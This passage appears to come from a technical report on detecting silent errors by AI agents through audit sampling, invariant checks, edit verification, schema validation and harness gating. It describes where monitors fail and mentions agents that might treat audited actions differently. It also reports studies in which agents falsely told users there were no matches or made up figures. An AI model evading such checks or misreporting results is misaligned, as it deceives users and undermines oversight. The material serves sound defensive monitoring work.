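The models did much better when the researchers attached a random number to each request. All four followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases, although only six of the numbers were low enough to require review. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers in trusted code. That code could also make the selection, since comparing a number with 0.01 doesn't require a language model. It should run outside the agent and withhold the result until the action is complete, so that the agent can't treat audited actions differently.

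### Spending review by stakes and reversibility

Since people can check only some actions, they should check those where a review is likely to prevent the most harm. A rough estimate of the benefit of reviewing one action is

probability of an error × reviewer's recall × loss that the review would prevent.

Suppose a review costs the shop $2 and catches 80% of errors. For a $60 refund with one matching order and a 0.5% chance of error, the expected benefit is 0.005 × 0.8 × $60 = $0.24, so the review isn't worth its cost. If two orders match and the agent guesses between them, the chance of error is about 50% and the benefit rises to $24, provided the reviewer asks the customer. If the agent is deleting a business client's records, with a 0.5% chance of error and a $10,000 loss if it makes one, the benefit is $40.

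Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses similar factors to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. It recommends more monitoring when the stakes are high, when the agent's actions are irreversible, and when the agent has wide powers, such as choosing and combining its own tools. Its examples of irreversible actions include transferring money, deleting data and sending messages.

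Whether an action can be undone also affects when to review it. If the shop can restore a deleted record from a backup, an audit the next day may be early enough, but otherwise somebody has to check before the deletion. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would help people decide where to take more care.

Agents don't reliably act more cautiously when more is at stake. Liu and colleagues found that models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Code or a person should therefore decide which actions need approval. The shop should also audit a small random sample of the actions it considers low-risk, since otherwise it may never find out that it has misjudged one of them.

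## Changing records and interfaces so that more errors show

A shop can reduce the number of errors that only a customer or an auditor can find. Whether an error is observable depends on what a monitor reads and tests, and the shop controls much of both. It can test more relationships in the records it already keeps, require agents to include more information in each action, or rewrite its rules in a form that software can enforce.

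### Testing more relationships in the same record

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 built simulated factories from short descriptions. One description specified four machines in a row, with room for three parts between neighboring machines. The researchers ran each simulation and compared its results with those of their own reference simulation. A simulation counted as valid if its throughput and utilization were within 5% of the reference and its queues and waiting times were within 15%.

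Of the 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model and 6 ran out of tokens. The other 30 were the silent errors described earlier. The build-and-run gate caught none of them, and the eight checks on the models' behavior flagged 16. Nearly all of those 16 contained the same mistake.

| Mistake | Models | Flagged by the eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a worker as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Doubles demand that had already doubled | 9 | 0 |
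| Uses the wrong unit of time | 3 | 1 |
| Adds a priority rule that the description lacks | 2 | 0 |
| Handles a forklift differently from the description | 1 | 0 |

In the most common mistake, the agent scheduled a break for two machines but not for the worker who operated them. A part interrupted by the break kept the worker occupied, so the model's output showed the worker as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. Throughput and queues were correct. One check looked for workers who were busy while their machine was stopped. It flagged all 15 models with this mistake and no valid ones, using only data that the simulator already recorded.

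The researchers knew about this mistake when they wrote the checks. They also planted 45 defects, such as wrong routes and capacities, in correct models. The eight checks caught 11 of these (24%), the build-and-run gate caught 4, and comparison with a reference model caught 32.

The checks also flagged 21 of the 207 valid models (10%). Most of these false alarms came from a check based on Little's law, which links three averages for any stable system that parts enter and leave:

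L = λW.

Here L is the average number of parts in the system, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and W is the average number of hours a part stays. If 30 parts arrive per hour and each stays 10 minutes, the system holds 30 × 1/6 = 5 parts on average. If a model's output has the same arrival rate and average stay but an average of eight parts, the model must contain a mistake, perhaps because it still counts parts that have left. The check works without information about the particular factory.

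Over a short period, however, the law can appear to fail in a correct model. Suppose 100 parts are waiting when a one-hour test begins, and a machine takes one every three minutes. Twenty parts leave during the hour, after waiting about half an hour on average, so a check that uses only those parts calculates λW as about 20 × 0.5 = 10. But the queue shrinks from 100 to 80, so L is about 90. The 80 parts still waiting count toward L but not toward W. Most of the false alarms came from large queues and short tests like this. The same effect caused the one flag on a model with the wrong unit of time, so that flag was a coincidence.

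Little's law cannot detect a wrong unit of time. If an agent reads minutes as hours, parts arrive at one-sixtieth of the correct rate and stay 60 times as long. In the example, λ falls from 30 to 0.5 and W rises from 1/6 to 10, so L is still 5.

Models built from misread descriptions passed the checks for a similar reason. One description said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. The wording was ambiguous, and all nine agents given this task doubled the demand again without asking about it. The resulting models neither lost nor duplicated parts, and their averages agreed, because each was a consistent model of a busier factory. To find the mistake, a monitor would have to compare the model's demand with the demand the engineer intended.

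### Comparing two models of the same factory

A second simulation of the same factory gives a monitor more relationships to test. The researchers had Opus rebuild a published simulation of a workshop that welds steel foundations for offshore wind turbines. Three versions it wrote from scratch in Python gave production times of 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, while the published simulation gave 4.84.

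The researchers traced the difference to a mistake in the published, expert-built model, where one operation occupied the wrong crane. After they corrected it, the published model gave a result of 4.98 days, and nine new models that Opus built from a corrected description came within 0.4% of that. Before the correction, the agent had simplified the rules in some of the models that came closest to the published result, so agreement with that result was poor evidence that a model was right.

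A comparison like this would not have exposed the doubled demand, because all nine agents misread that description in the same way.

### Which relationships to add

An added test helps only if the error affects what it measures. Cao and colleagues studied this with agents that wrote programs and checks on those programs. They kept the programs fixed and added tests. One task was the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers aboard rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never produced a result, and rescues fell to zero without triggering an alarm.

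The researchers added tests of other statistics in the game's records. The table gives the share of failures that raised no alarm in Seaquest, in a second game, Kangaroo, and in a task where the program adds and removes servers to keep a service within its targets.

| Added tests | Seaquest | Servers | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 65% | 48% |
| Unrelated to the change | 50% | 63% | 48% |
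| Informative about the change | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| 32 at random | 4% | 4% | 15% |

To choose the informative tests, the researchers looked for statistics that separated changed from unchanged runs of other programs, so they had to know about the change in advance. Choosing at random doesn't require this knowledge, and it probably works because a large set is likely to include a statistic that the change affects. If a change affects one statistic in ten, a random set of 32 will include at least one affected statistic 97% of the time (1 − 0.9³²).

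A monitor that recorded how often the diver check succeeded could also have revealed the failure, because the check succeeds regularly in normal play but never after the change. When the researchers monitored the normal range of both successes and failures for each Seaquest check, they missed 15% of program failures, compared with 61% when they used only the range of check failures. False alarm rates on unchanged runs were similar, at 4% and 3% respectively. The researchers chose these settings using the same program failures, and the method missed 48% of the failures of server programs written by six other models.

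Broader tests can also raise alarms over harmless changes. In the same three tasks, a general monitor built from normal runs raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. When the researchers told Codex, the strongest agent, to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

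A single well-chosen test can catch more failures. When the researchers told Codex that only its checks would call it back, it added a Seaquest check for whether a set time had passed without a rescue. New programs with this check missed 6% of failures, while programs written under the standard instructions missed 69%. Without the check, the new programs would have missed 70%. In AppWorld, where a program gets no feedback on whether its daily report is correct, Codex compared the answers to independent queries, and the share of failures missed fell from 95% to zero.

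### Shell commands

If nothing in the record conflicts with an error, a tool's designer can have the agent supply more information with each action. The extra information is redundant when the action is correct, but a mismatch between the two can expose a mistake.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) evaluates checks that use such redundancy before an action runs. It covers shell commands and file edits. Shell commands already have some redundancy, because most strings of characters are not valid commands. The verifier tests whether the command's syntax is valid, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program's help text lists the options used.

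Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a collection of examples written by people and made 7,944 invalid ones. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

| Error | Commands | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Program that does not exist | 1,986 | 100% |
| Malformed syntax | 1,986 | 100% |
| Invalid long option, such as `--colr` | 1,986 | 91.6% |
| Invalid short option, such as `-q` | 1,986 | 91.6% |

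All 198 false alarms came from options that a program accepts but that the verifier had not found in the program's help text. The syntax and program checks produced none. For example, `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, which a check based on incomplete help text could reject. Althoubi reduced false alarms to 7.0% by ignoring options with one dash and several letters, which are hard to interpret. Recall stayed the same, but only because none of the planted errors had that form.

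The perfect recall also follows from the test's design, because Althoubi confirmed the missing programs and malformed syntax with the same two tools the verifier uses. Many of these errors would have produced an error message when the command ran, so the check mainly gives the message earlier. The study included only 42 commands written by a real model, all of them valid, so it doesn't show how many of an agent's own mistakes the verifier would catch.

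### One edit by line number and by quoted text

The results for edits are more useful because editing errors often produce no message. Suppose a coding agent has to lower a shop's restocking fee from 15% to 10%. It reads a settings file, but a colleague inserts a line at the top before the agent's edit runs.

| Line | File when the agent reads it | File when the edit runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return_days = 30` | `currency = "USD"` |
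| 2 | `restocking_fee = 15` | `return_days = 30` |
| 3 | `max_refund = 500` | `restocking_fee = 15` |
| 4 | | `max_refund = 500` |

If the edit is "replace line 2 with `restocking_fee = 10`", it overwrites the return period, and the editing tool reports success. The file now sets the fee twice, first to 10 and then to 15. A program that keeps the last value will still charge 15%, and the shop no longer has a return period.

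If the edit is "replace `restocking_fee = 15` with `restocking_fee = 10`", the tool searches for the old text, finds it on line 3 and makes the right change. If the colleague had changed the fee to 12, the search would find nothing and the tool would reject the edit. The agent could then read the file again.

Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. The correct final file was set in advance, so a program could tell whether each edit had succeeded, failed with a message, or silently changed the wrong place. Every method in the table always worked when the file had not changed. The table shows the results after small changes to the file, such as new indentation or shifted lines.

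| How the edit identifies its place | Correct edit | Silent wrong edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Standard patch with surrounding lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When the text had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that located their target by quoting its exact text never changed the wrong place. They often failed, since even a change in indentation prevents an exact match, but each time the agent received a message it could act on.

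A quote can also match more than one place. The zeros for quoted text depend on the tool rejecting edits with such quotes. When Althoubi's tool used the first match instead, 2.0% of edits with exact quotes silently changed the wrong place. Names can be ambiguous too. When edits identified a whole function by its name, 12.7% replaced the wrong function, even though the file had not changed, because it contained several functions with that name. The request for "the headphones" is ambiguous in the same way.

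Approximate matching became much riskier when one edit contained several separate changes. The quotes were then shorter, and 39% of the edits silently changed the wrong place. Althoubi also built a stricter tool that requires a minimum amount of quoted text and accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best one. This tool made one silent wrong edit in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

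None of these tools checks whether the intended change is right. If the fee should have been 5%, or if the agent should have changed the return period instead, an edit with quoted text will still make the wrong change in the place the agent intended. The study doesn't measure how often files change after an agent reads them and before it edits them, because Althoubi introduced the changes.

### Rules that software can enforce

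A tool's documentation may include a rule that nothing enforces. One people-search service in the *SilentProbe* study describes an input as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The service accepts only certain department names, but its schema, the machine-readable description of its inputs, requires only text. If an agent asks for people in "engineering", the call passes every automatic check and the service returns no results. If the schema listed the accepted names, a validator could reject "engineering" and send back the list.

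To measure how much the form of a rule matters, the researchers compared three queries for each input: one that omitted the input, one with a valid value, and one with a plausible mistake, such as a synonym or another spelling. If the mistaken value returns the same results as the valid one, the service has interpreted it correctly. If it returns the same results as the query that omitted the input, the service has ignored it, which is a silent failure. It is also a silent failure if the mistaken value returns nothing when the valid value returns results.

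Researchers tested 219 mistaken values on services from 27 vendors. The services interpreted some of them correctly. Of the rest, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, but 44 of the 61 (72%) that broke a rule stated only in prose failed without producing one.

A validator in front of the services produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those calls never reached the vendors. Its messages identified the faulty input and listed the permitted values, while the vendors' own rejections stated only that the input was invalid. The result shows what software can do with a machine-readable rule, but not that vendors who write such rules handle mistakes better themselves. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs the validator.

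The researchers then gave 12 models ordinary search tasks. With the original schema, all 88 attempts on the department task used a value that the service didn't accept. After the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema, none of 89 attempts did.

Part of this improvement came from telling the models which values existed. Only 9 of 178 attempts failed on two other inputs, whose descriptions gave the permitted values in prose. A list in the schema also lets a validator catch the remaining mistakes. Across all the tasks with lists, 3 of 395 calls still used an unlisted value.

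Agents rarely recovered without the list. In 94 runs that ended with no results, they tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs, agents wrongly told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% they made up a figure.

Such gaps are common in published interfaces. The researchers also examined 721,320 inputs in 2,501 public descriptions of web services. Only 15.2% of the inputs had any rule that a validator could enforce, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema.

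A machine-readable rule still cannot detect a permitted value that is wrong for the request. Another service described a car's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. Asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible but wrong results. Once the schema included the code, the models chose it. But a validator would have accepted "used" with either schema, since some customers want ordinary used cars.

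### Withholding a suspect result

An agent may use a result even after a check has shown that it is wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compares warning the agent about such a result with withholding it. The harness, the code that runs the agent's tool calls, did the checks.

The agents had to count the records in a catalog that met two or three conditions. The researchers made the catalog service return wrong counts without an error, for example by ignoring a condition. To detect this, the harness sent two more queries and tested whether

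N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the count that the service returns. Suppose the catalog has 150 human samples, of which 60 are blood. A correct service returns 60 for human blood samples and 90 for other human samples, which add up to 150. A service that ignores the condition about blood returns 150 for both, and the sum of 300 exposes the fault.

The table gives average results for seven open-weight models.

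| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when the service was faulty | Right answers when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone barely helped. Agents often mentioned it but still reported the suspect count. Allowing agents to say that the count could not be determined helped some models much more than others, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave wrong answers in more than 4% of faulty runs. On three GPT-5.6 models, withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

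Withholding mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. When the service was faulty, the share of right answers from the open models also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks involved a fault, agents with this harness would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

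The check also misses faults that affect all its queries consistently. If a service treats "cell" and "cellular" as the same word, it does so both in queries that include the condition and in queries that exclude it, so the counts still add up. The check flagged none of the 36 tasks with this kind of fault, although 32 of the counts were wrong. In tests without a model on six new types of fault, withholding answers reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5% and right answers from 38.9% to 19.0%.

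Agents recovered more often when the harness could reject a bad query before it ran. In tests on nine public research databases, the researchers changed the name of one filter in the documentation. The harness's full set of checks reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Comparing each filter's name with the service's published list worked just as well alone. After a rejection, the agents presumably looked for the right name, whereas a failed count left them without a number to report. This comparison didn't help when the filter's name was valid but the documentation gave the wrong date format.

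### Where the extra information comes from

Redundant information exposes an error only if it doesn't contain the same error. The extra counts come from the same service as the original one, so the same misreading can affect all of them. A quote in an edit is useful because the agent took it from an earlier version of the file. If the editing tool instead copied the quote from line 2 when the edit ran, the quote would always match.

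Suppose the shop requires every refund call to include the order's date as well as its number. The customer ordered the wired headphones on March 3 and the wireless ones on March 12. The agent wrongly chooses the wired pair, looks up that order and copies its date. The date matches the order's record, so the gate allows the refund. Requiring the date could catch a mistyped order number, but not the wrong choice of headphones, because the agent took both the number and the date from the wrong order.

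If the customer instead enters the date on a form that sends it straight to the gate, the gate compares March 12 with March 3 and rejects the refund. The agent must not be able to change that date. It also shouldn't suggest a date by asking, "Is this about your order of March 3?", because a customer who doesn't remember may just say yes.

The chance that the gate misses a wrong choice is

P(the supplied date matches the chosen order | the agent chose the wrong order).

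If the agent copies the date from the order it chose, the gate misses every wrong choice. Suppose instead that customers supply the date, and that 90% give the right one while the rest give a date that matches neither order. Suppose also that 5% of customers with two matching orders placed both on the same day. The gate then misses 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of wrong choices, but it also rejects the 10% of correct refunds for which the customer gave the wrong date. These figures are invented, but a real shop would face the same trade-off. When the gate rejects a refund, the shop could ask the customer which item she means.

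More tests on existing records can help in the same way if those records come from another source, such as the return label in the earlier example or the warehouse's list of returned items. But if the shop pays refunds before customers send anything back, the warehouse has no record to compare.

A machine-readable rule could limit the refund tool to orders that belong to the customer and are still within the return period. This would block a refund on a stranger's order but allow one on either pair of headphones. The shop could instead show the customer her orders, have her select one, and allow a refund only on that order. The tool could then block the refund if the agent chose the wrong pair. If the customer selected the wrong pair herself, the refund would match her selection and go through.
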